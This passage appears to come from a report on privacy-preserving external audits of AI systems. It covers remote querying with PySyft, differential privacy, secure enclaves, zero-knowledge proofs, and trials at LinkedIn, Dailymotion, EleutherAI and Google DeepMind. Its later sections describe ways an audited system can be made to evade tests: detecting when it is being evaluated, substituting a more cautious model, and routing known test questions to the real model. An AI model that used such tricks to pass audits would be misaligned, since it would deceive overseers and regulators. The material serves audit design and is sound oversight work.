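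OpenMined uses the example of a hospital and a bank to explain why a suitable intermediary is hard to find. The intermediary must understand medicine and banking well enough to recognize an improper use of the data. But organisations with that expertise usually work in those industries, so they may be competitors, suppliers or customers of the data holders.

Each additional data holder makes it harder to find an organisation that all of them accept. Suppose 100 organisations could do the work, and each data holder has a 30% chance of accepting any given one, independently of the other holders. With *n* data holders, the expected number of organisations acceptable to all is 100 × 0.3ⁿ.

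| Data holders | Intermediaries acceptable to all | Pairs of data holders that might come into conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 0 |
| 2 | 9 | 1 |
| 3 | 2.7 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 6 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 10 |

The number of candidates acceptable to every data holder could fall more slowly than it would if their choices were independent, because many might accept the same intermediary, such as a national statistics office. But each additional data holder can only remove candidates from the list. Each one also gives the intermediary another subject to understand and adds another party that may suspect favouritism.

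OpenMined concludes that no intermediary could be both expert in and neutral towards every area that AI affects, from medicine and finance to education and politics. But OpenMined was promoting software meant to replace intermediaries, and few audits touch all of those areas. Researchers working with one company and one school authority may well find a suitable intermediary. The objection is much stronger for a study of a chatbot's effects on a whole population, whose records are spread over thousands of schools and clinics.

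### Auditing the chatbot under a contract

The chatbot company could vet the auditor, sign a non-disclosure agreement and send a copy of all 10 million conversations. The auditor would then have time to look for the harmful conversations with teenagers that the labelling program missed. Each one takes about 83 hours of reading to find, so finding 20 would take about 1,660 hours. That is about ten weeks of work for four people, too long for a short visit to the company's premises.

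The company would lose control of the log, and its 5 million users would depend on the security of an office they had never heard of. Sending a random sample of 100,000 conversations from each group would expose only 2% of the log.

The company might prefer to run the auditor's program itself and return two percentages. No private data would leave, but the company could repeat Facebook's mistake. For example, it might run the program only on accounts with a confirmed age, which might cover only half of the under-18s' conversations.

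| Under-18s' conversations | Total | Harmful | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed age | 500,000 | 600 | 0.12% |
| Unconfirmed age | 500,000 | 1,400 | 0.28% |
| All | 1 million | 2,000 | 0.2% |

If the adults' rate stayed at 0.1%, the auditor would report a gap of 0.02 percentage points when the true gap was 0.1. Running the program again would produce the same wrong answer. The auditor might notice the omission by comparing the number of conversations with a total the company had given its investors.

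The two sides should agree on publication before the auditor sees anything, because if they wait, the company may already know whether the results favor it. The contract could guarantee the auditor's right to publish both percentages and to say what the company had removed, while keeping the conversations secret.

Neither arrangement would show whether the harmful replies hurt anyone. To find out, the auditor would need records from schools or clinics, and an intermediary that both the company and those institutions would trust with what teenagers had written in private.

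## Can an auditor get an answer without receiving the data or the model?

A company that runs an auditor's program on its own records doesn't have to send the records anywhere. But the auditor has to write the program without knowing what the records look like, and one misspelt column name can stop it from running. OpenMined built PySyft, a free software library, to make these exchanges easier through remote querying. The auditor gets a fake copy of the records to practise on, and the owner can approve each question before the auditor receives the answer. Much of the published evidence about PySyft comes from OpenMined or its partners.

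### How a remote query works

OpenMined's 2023 tutorial uses a small log of text produced by GPT-2, an old language model. The owner and the auditor go through seven steps:

1. The owner chooses a set-up to suit its budget, the type of question and how far the two sides trust each other.
2. The owner starts a server on machines it controls.
3. The owner loads the real log and a fake one, known as mock data, which has the same size and columns but invented values.
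4. The auditor opens an account, downloads the fake log, writes a program, tests it and submits it with a description of its purpose.
5. The owner reads the program, can try it on the fake log, and decides whether to run it on the real one.
6. The two sides discuss any changes, for instance if the output would reveal too much.
7. The auditor downloads the approved result.

Each request ties the program to one dataset, so an auditor can't get approval to run a program on a harmless table and then run it on a sensitive one. *Multi-center Medical Data Mining with FL-Net* (2026), which assesses PySyft for medical research, describes a request as a reusable, unalterable record of the code. But it found that a result is no longer linked to the request once the researcher retrieves it, so an auditor who submits 30 versions of a program needs to write down which one produced the published number.

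OpenMined presents the method as a combination of three older routes. The auditor downloads files and writes code at home, as with an open release. They can ask almost anything that code can express, as they could on the owner's premises, but they receive only what the owner has approved, as with an ordinary API. The auditor gets an answer without ever holding a copy of the real log and its millions of conversations. The resemblance to open release is the weakest of the three, because an auditor who browses real data may notice something unexpected that invented data can't contain.

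### The chatbot question as a remote query

The invented chatbot company could load its 10 million conversations onto such a server, along with a fake log that has the same columns for the message, the reply, the time and the user's stated age. The auditor writes a program that labels harmful replies and counts them by age group. An employee checks that the program returns only four numbers and approves it. The auditor learns that the program flagged 3,000 of 1 million conversations with under-18s and 10,000 of 9 million with adults.

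On the company's premises, the auditor could read some of the flagged conversations and correct for slang the program had misread, which lowered the ratio between the two rates from 2.7 to 1.9. A remote auditor can't do this and might publish the uncorrected 2.7. They wouldn't discover the error from the fake log, because whoever invented the teenagers' messages may not have known the slang either.

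The auditor could test the labelling program beforehand on conversations donated by teenage volunteers, although volunteers may write differently from other users. Or the company's staff could read a random sample of flagged conversations and report how many were harmful, but the auditor would then be relying on the company's idea of harm.

Follow-up questions take fairly little extra work. If each review takes two working days, four successive questions take eight days. That is slower than working on the company's premises, but the company doesn't have to build a new API function for each question.

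### How approved answers can leak

Trask and colleagues distinguish input privacy, which keeps the underlying material hidden, from output privacy, which stops people from inferring that material from the answer. They compare input privacy to putting a letter in an envelope, and output privacy to leaving sensitive details out of the letter. Keeping the log on the company's server provides input privacy. What the answers reveal depends on the owner's review, and even a careful reviewer can approve too much.

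Suppose an auditor asks how many harmful replies 100 users in one village received, and the answer is 37. The auditor then asks about 99 of the same users, and the answer is 34. The remaining user must have received three. Both answers are group totals, and a reviewer who saw the requests a month apart might approve each of them. This is called a differencing attack, though it can happen by accident, for example if the auditor finds that one account belonged to a company tester, removes it and runs the program again.

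A minimum group size doesn't prevent differencing, since subtracting the total for 1,000 users from the total for those users plus one more reveals the added user's value. Subtraction can also reveal categories that were hidden because they were small. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) gives the example of a group of 100 conversations, with 70% reported as showing low frustration and 29% as medium. The remaining category is too small to report, but subtraction shows that one conversation showed high frustration. Anthropic doesn't treat this as a privacy harm unless it helps someone learn about an identifiable person or organisation.

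### Differential privacy

One remedy is to add a small random error to every answer. NIST, the US standards institute, describes differential privacy as a technology that quantifies the risk to individuals when their information appears in a dataset. The guarantee compares the dataset with and without one person's record. For any possible answer,

probability with the record ≤ e^ε × probability without the record

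and the same holds with the two sides swapped. The privacy parameter ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. At ε = 1, one person's record can make an answer at most 2.7 times more or less likely, so anyone who sees the answer learns little about whether that person was in the data. At ε = 10, the factor is about 22,000, which is hardly a guarantee at all. An owner who announces that it uses differential privacy without giving ε has therefore told an auditor very little. NIST published Near, Darais and colleagues (2025), *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, to help people judge such promises.

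A common method adds Laplace noise, a random number that is usually close to zero and is equally likely to be positive or negative. Its size follows from two formulas:

scale = the most that one person can change the answer ÷ ε

standard deviation = √2 × scale

Suppose 310 of 10,000 users received a harmful reply, and each user has one record. Adding or removing a person changes the count by at most 1, so at ε = 1 the noise added for privacy has a standard deviation of about 1.4. The published count would be within 3 of the true count about 95% of the time, and the auditor would still report a rate of 3.1%. Chance alone would make the count vary by about 17 from one group of 10,000 similar users to another, so for a question like this the added noise barely reduces the auditor's accuracy.

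The same noise also makes the subtraction unreliable. If both counts contain it, their difference has a standard deviation of 2. The true difference is 1 if the last user received a harmful reply and 0 if not, but someone subtracting the noisy counts might get −2 or 3.

An auditor could remove most of the noise by asking the same question 100 times and averaging the answers, which would reduce the standard deviation to 0.14. To prevent this, the owner sets a privacy budget, a limit on the total ε of all the answers. With a budget of 1 spread evenly over 20 questions, each answer gets ε = 0.05 and noise with a standard deviation of 28. That much noise would obscure a count of 12, though a count of 310 would still be usable.

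Chatbot users usually have several conversations each, so the noise has to be larger to hide any one user's conversations. If the company counted at most ten conversations per user, the standard deviation at ε = 1 would be 14, which is small compared with the 3,000 flagged conversations with under-18s. But the limit would leave out most of what the heaviest users typed, and they may be the people at greatest risk. In a village count, noise of that size would hide the only 15-year-old who used the chatbot, as intended, but it would also hide a harm that had affected a dozen children there.

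Adding noise to a final count distorts an audit less than altering the records the auditor works from. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated audits of two models, one predicting whether offenders would reoffend and the other predicting healthcare coverage. They found that removing or anonymizing parts of individual records could sharply increase the auditor's errors, even in one of the simplest audit tasks, measuring gaps between groups. They expect differential privacy to work well for totals that one record barely changes. They also warn that synthetic data, artificial records that imitate the statistics of real ones, may lose outliers, who are more likely to belong to minorities. This favours running code on the original records, adding noise only at the end, and using PySyft's fake data only to test code, not to produce findings.

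### Trials at LinkedIn and Dailymotion

After the 2019 terrorist attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, governments and technology companies formed the Christchurch Call to reduce extremist content online. In 2022, New Zealand, the United States, Microsoft and Twitter began a related project that funded work on PySyft. OpenMined's *Announcing our partnership with Twitter to advance algorithmic transparency* cautioned that the nonprofit was "still testing" whether such methods could work. Beers and Toner mention a collaboration with Twitter in the project's first phase, which ended in November 2023, but the UK government's case study, *OpenMined*, lists deployments only at LinkedIn and the French video platform Dailymotion.

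Four outside researchers, three in the United States and one in Britain, sent queries to both platforms. The table draws on *Private Map-Secure Reduce* (2025) by Wagh, Stibler and colleagues, most of whom work for OpenMined, and on an account by OpenDP, whose software added the noise.

| | LinkedIn | Dailymotion |
|---|---|---|
| Data | About 70 million records, each showing the top-ranked post in a user's feed during one session | 10 million records of recommended videos |
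| Protection | Differential privacy, with budgets set by LinkedIn | Staff reviewed each query |
| One question | How does the choice of algorithm affect job adverts? | Do some algorithms promote more suggestive videos? |
| Share of recommendations going to the top 10% | 25% with the AI ranker | 75% with the main algorithm |

Dailymotion's main algorithm, which handled 77% of traffic, recommended videos across the full range of the company's suggestiveness score. Two others recommended only videos in the lower half of that range. According to Beers and Toner, the researchers concluded that the algorithms did not disproportionately amplify highly suggestive content. The UK case study describes all results as differentially private, but Wagh and colleagues report that Dailymotion chose manual approval instead of requiring differential privacy, as LinkedIn had. The researchers did add noise to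 their measure of inequality.

The trials produced answers about live commercial systems without showing the researchers any user's records. According to OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing*, this also freed the researchers from legal liability for the data. Beers and Toner add that it avoided an extensive legal review, which is a practical advantage over sending an auditor a copy under contract.

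Wagh and colleagues report that technology, finance and law accounted for two to three times as many LinkedIn posts as their share of US employment would suggest, and treat this as evidence that the method can uncover algorithmic bias. But the same pattern would appear if programmers and lawyers post on LinkedIn more than cleaners do. To separate the two explanations, an auditor would have to compare what people posted with what the feed showed.

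The trial at LinkedIn also tested the fake data. Wagh and colleagues write that the researchers could not have run their queries without it, but that it was sometimes misleading. It was smaller and tidier than the real data, which had many more extreme values, so the researchers had to make further requests to learn about the real data. Under differential privacy, each request uses up some of the privacy budget, so poor fake data can leave an auditor with less of it for the actual question.

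### Searching a hidden training dataset

EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, worked with OpenMined to test whether an outsider could search a language model's training data without being able to read it. EleutherAI held over 200,000 documents from two existing text collections and a non-public set that the UK's AI Safety Institute provided. The evaluator searched for three fairly harmless biological subjects as stand-ins for dangerous pathogens.

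The evaluator studied fake data, wrote a keyword search that gives more weight to rare words, and sent the code for approval. The search flagged about 60 documents, which EleutherAI inspected, releasing only a summary. The table shows how accurate the search was.

| Search term | Share of flagged documents that were relevant | Share of relevant documents found |
|---|---|---|
| subtilis (a soil bacterium) | 79% | 79% |
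| RSV (a respiratory virus) | 11% | 60% |
| influenza | 21% | 57% |

The low figures come from the search method, which EleutherAI chose for illustration, and a more sophisticated search would probably do better. They matter for remote querying because the evaluator couldn't have calculated them alone. EleutherAI already knew which documents were relevant, but in an ordinary audit nobody would. An evaluator who saw only that a search for "RSV" produced some hits might report that the dataset contained the material, even if most of the hits were mistakes. EleutherAI concluded that evaluators must measure how well their method works before they run it on hidden data, and suggested that an owner could release a few of the documents for the evaluator to read.

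OpenMined's stated aim in *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data* was to find out whether such an evaluation was possible, and the demonstration shows that it was. It doesn't show how a commercial owner would behave, because EleutherAI was a willing partner with no product to protect from a bad result.

### Outside questions about real conversations

A closer match to the chatbot example came in August 2026, with a different tool. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* describes a pilot in which teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR each studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May without reading any. The teams wrote questions in ordinary language, such as what kind of guidance a person was asking for. Claude answered them for every conversation, and the teams received descriptions of groups of similar answers, with the number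 of conversations in each group.

The Stanford team found that in over half of the conversations, people handed Claude consequential tasks, meaning ones that affect others or are hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such tasks for themselves. Anthropic's agreements let the teams publish findings inconvenient for the company. Anthropic withheld or edited groups covering less than 5% of conversations in each study, mostly ones that described ways around its safeguards. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London then spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results and failed, although they linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source project.

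The teams practised on WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic, and some questions that had worked well on it produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic. Anthropic removed one question's results from Oxford's data because it suspected that bad wording had spoiled them. It described the pilot as slow and resource-intensive, even with only three partners, all of whom it already knew.

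An auditor who used this tool to compare harmful replies to teenagers and adults would have to word the question carefully. Anthropic warns that Claude tends to name a problem in a conversation even when the problem is trivial, and advises giving it the option to answer that there is nothing to report.

Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, used similar precautions to study about 1.1 million conversations. Software classified the messages, and none of the researchers read them. To compare users by job and education, the team used a data clean room. According to Harvard's summary, an outside vendor held the data, and the researchers could run only queries approved in advance. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* adds that the clean room gave results only for groups of at least 100 users. Several of the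 researchers worked for OpenAI, so this was not an external audit. The sample also excluded anyone who had given an age under 18, so an outsider with full access to the sample could not have learned what happened to those users.

### Does remote querying remove the tradeoff?

The UK case study claims that the platform trials showed "privacy, security, and IP are no longer legitimate barriers" to outside oversight of AI, but it warns on the same page that PySyft was not ready for trials on private data without OpenMined's help. Beers and Toner's more modest claim, that owners can no longer use these concerns as conclusive excuses, is easier to defend, at least for questions with a numerical answer. For example, a company that refused on privacy grounds to count harmful replies by age group would have to explain how a noisy total put anyone's privacy at risk.

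The claim is weaker for trade secrets. Differential privacy hides one person's contribution to a total but not the total itself, which may be the company's secret. If 12% of a model's training documents came from a certain news archive, noise would barely change that figure, and a competitor could use it. The owner would have to decide whether to release the answer, as it would without PySyft.

Reviewing code also takes skilled work. If an auditor sends 40 requests and each takes five hours to check, the owner spends 200 hours on one audit. The reviewer has to look for tricks as well as mistakes, since a dishonest auditor could write a program that returned a harmless-looking average with someone's age hidden in its last few digits. A privacy budget that software enforces, as at LinkedIn, can replace some of this work. Reading the code also shows the owner what the auditor suspects. OpenMined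 has been developing ways to keep the code private, but the owner could then no longer read what it was approving.

Open-ended exploration is still the hardest part of auditing remotely. Someone working from fake transcripts of OpenAI's hacking incident would never have seen "PHASEONE", the agent's name that first misled the researchers. Remote querying works best for checking a claim or measuring something the auditor can already define. An auditor looking for unknown problems still needs to read some real material, perhaps a small sample on the owner's premises, before writing queries for the rest.

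These trials did not test access to a model's internals either. OpenMined's tutorial covers fixed datasets such as logs and training data, and EleutherAI lists weights and activations as subjects for future work.

In the deployments that Beers and Toner describe, the owner could refuse any question. They suggest that legislation could require owners to accept important research they would rather decline. In OpenMined's tutorial, the owner sees the real answer before deciding whether to release it. A company could approve flattering results, reject an unflattering one and give privacy as the reason. The two sides could reduce this risk by agreeing on the code and the release rules before anyone runs the code on the real data, and by letting the auditor publish a list of refused requests.

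The owner also controls what goes onto the server. OpenMined acknowledges that in its simplest set-up, the auditor has to trust that the data are genuine, because the auditor never sees them. A company could accidentally leave out data, as Facebook did with half its US users, and a dishonest one could delete the worst conversations before loading the log. The auditor could submit code that looks for test conversations in the log, as an auditor on the premises could, but that would expose only a careless omission. OpenMined's more advanced set-ups are meant to let the auditor verify what is on the server, partly through secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a processor that can report which program they are running.

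## Can hardware or cryptography protect both sides and prove which system was tested?

When an auditor queries a model remotely, the owner learns what the auditor is testing for, and the auditor can't tell whether the owner has loaded the same model that its customers use. Secure enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs can help with both problems. A secure enclave reports which program it is running and hides data from the machine's operator. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

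### Why auditors keep their tests secret

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that an audit should protect the auditor's secrets as well as the owner's. They list what each side wants to keep private and what it needs from the other side. A mutual privacy problem arises when both of these hold:

owner's private information ∩ auditor's needs ≠ ∅

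auditor's private information ∩ owner's needs ≠ ∅

Here ∩ means the overlap between two lists, and ∅ means an empty list. For example, the auditor may need access to the weights, which the owner wants to hide. The owner may want to watch the auditor's work to make sure it stays within agreed limits, which would reveal the test questions to the owner.

Auditors hide their questions mainly to keep them out of training data, where a model could memorize the answers. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence of such leaks in about half of the 31 models it tested. An owner can promise not to record an auditor's messages, but the auditor can't check that the promise is kept. The makers of the ARC-AGI benchmark therefore keep one set of questions away from commercial APIs and test the models offered through those APIs on a separate "semi-private"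 set. Auditors also hide some questions, such as those about cyberattacks, because malicious people could misuse them.

An owner who knows the test can prepare for it. Volkswagen sold cars with software that detected official emissions tests from steering wheel position, speed and other signs, and adjusted the emission controls accordingly. Bucknall and colleagues point out that an AI company wouldn't need such software, because it usually knows when a test is happening and controls the system throughout.

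Hiding the auditor's methods and questions from the owner also has drawbacks. After an early audit of one of its models, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more if it had known their methods. An owner also can't fix the answers that failed unless the auditor shares some of the questions afterwards.

### Detecting a substitute model

An owner could give the auditor a more cautious model than the one its customers use, or switch to a cheaper model after the audit. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested ways to detect such a switch through an API. Many of their substitutes were quantized models, which store the same weights with less precision and are cheaper to run.

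| Method | What happened |
|---|---|
| Train a classifier to recognize the model's writing | About 50% accuracy on quantized versions, no better than guessing |
| Ask the model what it is | It gave its family name at best, and a system prompt could change the answer |
| Compare benchmark scores | Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on one test, and its quantized version 77.8% |
| Compare the statistics of many replies | No better than chance when the substitute wrote 20% of them |
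| Compare word probabilities | The strongest signal, but many APIs hide them or show only a few |

A dishonest provider could also recognize well-known test questions and send only those to the real model.

*API-TAIL* (2026), by TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a more sensitive way to detect providers that send some customer requests to a cheaper model. The auditor sends 200 messages and uses a copy of the advertised model to calculate how surprising each reply would be if that model had written it. Honest providers choose different settings, which can make all the replies a little more or less surprising, so the method first corrects for any shift across the batch. It then counts the replies that still look unusual.

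In simulated audits where a substitute wrote 10% of the replies, the test caught it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It wrongly flagged honest providers at most 6.9% of the time, and each audit cost less than 16 cents in API fees. But the test nearly always failed when the substitute was the previous version of the advertised model, running on the developer's own platform. It caught that version only 7% of the time, even when the version wrote a quarter of the replies.

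The method requires the advertised model's weights, so it suits open models that many companies host. An outside auditor of a closed model has no copy of the weights to compare with.

A hash, a short code computed from a file, could identify the model exactly, because changing even one weight would change the code. But an owner could send the auditor the hash of one model while running another, so the auditor also needs evidence that the model being run is the one that was hashed.

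### How a secure enclave works

Trask, Messing and colleagues explain how an owner and an auditor can use an enclave to run a test together:

1. The chip maker burns secret numbers into each chip, from which the chip derives a private key for signing. The maker publishes certificates for the matching public keys, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.
2. One side starts the enclave, often on a rented cloud machine. The chip creates a temporary key, encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory, and destroys the key when the enclave stops.
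3. The chip takes a measurement, which means that it computes a hash of each layer of software as it loads.
4. The chip signs a report of these hashes. This is called attestation. Each side supplies a random number that must appear in the report, so nobody can pass off an old report as new.
5. Each side compares the hashes with those of the software it agreed to. If they match, the owner encrypts the model, the auditor encrypts the test, and both send them to the enclave.
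6. The enclave decrypts both, runs the test, sends the result to whoever the two sides have agreed should receive it, and shuts down.

Attestation identifies a program but doesn't make it safe. A program that secretly posted the weights on the internet could still produce a valid report. Both sides need to know what the software does, ideally by building it themselves from public source code and checking that they get the same hash.

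This is awkward when the code itself is secret. The owner may want to hide how its software runs the model, and the auditor may want to hide how the test scores the answers. Trask, Messing and colleagues suggest letting each side hide parts of its code, while the enclave checks that the hidden parts use only operations from an approved list. The list would allow multiplying two tables of numbers, for example, but not sending a message over the network.

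Large models also need a graphics processor (GPU), and NVIDIA's H100 was the first GPU with an enclave. According to Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), the ordinary processor beside it must have an enclave too, because it handles the weights and the users' messages unencrypted.

### From GPT-2 to Gemini

In 2024, OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) tested a secure enclave on an H100 GPU in Microsoft's cloud. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes it as the first practical test of H100 enclaves for AI evaluation across two organisations. The test used GPT-2 in place of Anthropic's private models, and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of the institute's confidential tests.

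The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and the participants spent the rest preparing and approving the computation. At that rate, an audit with 40 separate programs would take about 18 hours of joint meetings. The researcher could also see the model's architecture (how its layers fit together), which a company might want to hide.

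OpenMined's *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with PETs* describes the 2024 test as a trial of safety evaluations of frontier models. That overstates it, because the test used GPT-2, which anyone could download. A later OpenMined post, *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, acknowledges that the test did not protect either organisation's real secrets.

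In August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a test that protected both sides. Google DeepMind supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of its smaller private models. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, tested it with unpublished questions from the industry body MLCommons, on subjects such as self-harm, hate speech and cyberattacks. No model had processed these questions before. The Singapore AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own questions about harmful content in Singapore. Google couldn't see the questions or the replies, and the evaluators couldn't see the weights. AVERI's staff could read and judge the replies, which an auditor who receives only totals can't do.

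Trask, Messing and colleagues describe gaps in the pilot. Google's software for running the model included private parts, and replacing them with public ones would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI accepted the set-up without being able to inspect all the code. There was also one layer of the software that outsiders couldn't rebuild to check its hash. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report, and Google owned the cloud. AVERI therefore had to trust Google more than an ideal enclave would require. The paper gives no scores for Gemini, so it is evidence about the method but not about the model's safety.

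### How much enclaves slow an audit down

The cost depends mainly on the hardware. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) ran three standard benchmarks on Llama 3.1 8B in an Amazon enclave that had no GPU. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, compared with $2.61 on a similar processor without the enclave and $0.12 on a GPU. The enclave multiplied the cost by 2.2, and the lack of a GPU multiplied it by another 22. The enclave's limited memory forced the researchers to quantize the model, which scored 51.4% on a knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the unquantized version on the GPU.

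GPU enclaves add much less overhead. Cai and colleagues found that an H100 enclave cut the throughput of a model of the same size by 15% when the model served one request at a time and by 3% when it served 64 at once.

An enclave slows a model more when auditors use white-box tools. Pour Demain, a policy think tank in Brussels, ran GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, in an enclave across eight GPUs. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports that the enclave slowed ordinary use by about 7%, but by 33% when software was copying out the model's activations. That software makes the CPU send instructions to the GPU one at a time, and each has to cross an encrypted link. McCann-Sayles and Verma work for Tinfoil, which provided the enclave service. Even so, a third more computing time would be a modest burden in return for white-box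 access to a closed model.

The enclave would also have to limit which activations leave it, since activations can reveal the weights. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a standard interface for accessing activations, with limits on how much the auditor can export.

### How a zero-knowledge audit works

A zero-knowledge proof lets the owner keep everything on its own machines, and the auditor doesn't have to trust the hardware. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues built a two-stage system of this kind called ZkAudit, described in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024).

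In the first stage, the owner publishes a commitment to its training data. Like a hash, a commitment fixes the data without revealing it. The owner trains the model on the examples in an order set by a public source of random numbers, so it can't influence the result by choosing the order. It then publishes a commitment to the final weights, with proofs that each training step followed from the one before.

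In the second stage, the auditor sends a question in the form of a program. The owner runs it and publishes the answer, with a proof that the program ran correctly on the data and weights the owner committed to earlier. An owner who had trained on a certain book couldn't drop it from the dataset for the audit, because the dataset would no longer match the commitment.

The proof works by turning the calculation into polynomials, such as 3x² + 2x + 1. If the owner cheats, even in a single number, the result is a different polynomial. Two different polynomials of degree d (the highest power of x) can agree at no more than d points, so the auditor can compare them at one random point. If the degree is a million and there are 2¹²⁴ points to choose from,

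chance of missing the cheat ≤ 1,000,000 ÷ 2¹²⁴ ≈ 5 × 10⁻³²

Extra random numbers mask the owner's data, so the check doesn't reveal it.

Checking a ZkAudit proof takes about 10 milliseconds, but making one takes far longer. The researchers tested ZkAudit on small image classifiers and a small film recommender.

| What the proof covers | Reported time or cost |
|---|---|
| One training step on one example, recommender | 3 to 24 seconds |
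| One training step on one image, image classifier | 48 to 328 seconds |
| Whether the recommender ranks an item suspiciously low, to within 5% | $0.42 |
| The same, to within 1% | $10.59 |
| Whether 1,020 training images resemble a copyright holder's work | $108 |
| How the recommender would behave if its inputs had been different, which requires training it twice | $8,456 |

The times vary with the precision of the arithmetic. At the highest precision, the image classifiers lost less than one percentage point of accuracy.

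ZkAudit reveals the model's architecture and can't detect deliberately corrupted training data. The owner also sees the auditor's program, so the system protects only the owner's secrets.

### What larger models cost to prove

Language models are much larger than ZkAudit's classifiers, and most research on proofs for them covers how a model computed its answers rather than how it was trained. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues) described zero-knowledge proofs as infeasible for large models. By November, Solberg had used a single GPU to prove how a model with 32 billion parameters computed its answers. His paper, *Sable*, also describes three other systems: zkLLM, Qu, Sun and colleagues' *zkGPT*, and Anthropic's FlashProve.

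| System | Model | Time to make the proof | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkGPT | GPT-2 | About 22 seconds | Yes |
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 388 seconds | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 | Yes |

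The zkLLM time comes from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). That paper also presents a far faster method, but the method's proofs contain some of the model's weights, so it wouldn't suit an owner who wants to keep them secret.

The times can't be compared fairly because the hardware and the amount of text differ. The method also makes a large difference, even for GPT-2. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports 104 seconds for the small version of GPT-2 and 526 seconds for the large one, with only 16 tokens of text.

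Proving 4,096 tokens with Sable costs 6.4 cents and takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing them. Sable isn't zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model's weights. FlashProve hides the weights, but its default proof checks only one token of a reply. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes a way to prove each response of a commercial API with no limit on the number of proofs.

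These proofs also require changing the model slightly. Ordinary models use arithmetic whose rounding can vary between machines, which makes an exact proof impossible, so Sable and FlashProve convert the model to whole-number arithmetic. Sable's version of Qwen2.5 picks the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time. The proof covers only the converted version, so it would mean little to customers whose replies came from the original.

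Proving how a language model was trained is further behind. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proving times of 16 to 131 seconds for a 512-token challenge on models with 0.125 to 13 billion parameters. Large language models train on trillions of tokens.

### Multi-party computation

Secure multi-party computation lets several organisations calculate something together without showing one another their data. Suppose three schools want to know their total absences. Each splits its number into three random-looking parts that add up to it, keeps one and sends one to each of the other schools. Each then announces the sum of the parts it holds, and the three sums add up to the total. More complicated calculations require far more messages, especially if some participants might cheat. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues estimate that training even a small image classifier this way could involve sending 5 petabytes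 of data, at a cost of $450,000. The method is therefore much better suited to combining a few totals than to auditing a large model.

### Who has to trust the hardware

An enclave is only as secure as the chip it runs on. In 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat several widely used enclaves. This is a particular problem for audits, because the owner may run the building that houses the server. A neutral data centre would be safer. Unmitigated Risk (2026), a security blog that supports the technology, warns that the list of known vulnerabilities grows every year.

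If an enclave failed, the owner could lose its model's weights, while the auditor might lose only a set of test questions, which would take time and money to replace. An owner may therefore accept enclaves for an older model before it trusts them with its best one.

Both sides also have to trust the chip maker, which vouches for the keys and writes low-level software that nobody else can inspect. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several makers' chips. This would make a forged result easier to spot, but the secrets would be in more places, and a single broken enclave could leak them. Zero-knowledge proofs remove the need to trust a chip maker but require much more computation.

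### From the audit to each answer

An attested audit shows that a particular model passed a test, but not that the same model answered a customer's question a month later. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the public service also runs in an enclave, which checks the model's hash against the audited one before it starts. Each reply comes with a signed statement linking the model, the user's message, the reply and the audit result. A user who received a harmful reply could show a regulator that it came from the audited model.

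Companies already run services of this kind for purposes other than audits. Google's *Private AI Compute* uses attestation to connect people's devices to a sealed part of its cloud, to protect their privacy. The same approach could let users check which model they are talking to.

An owner could use proofs instead, without proving every reply. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 million replies a day, and proving each one costs 6.4 cents. Proving all of them would cost $6.4 million a day. But the owner could publish a commitment to the day's replies, and an auditor could then pick 1,000 at random for it to prove, at a cost of $64. If another model had written 1% of the replies, the chance of picking none of them would be

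0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.004%

The auditor would also have to check that the commitment included replies real users had received, since the owner could otherwise leave out the ones it couldn't prove.

The hash has to cover the system prompt and filters as well as the weights, because otherwise the owner could change the chatbot's behaviour without changing the hash. But then every small update would produce a new hash that doesn't match the audited system's. Cryptography can't determine which changes require a new test, so the owner and the auditor would need to agree on a rule.

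### The chatbot's log

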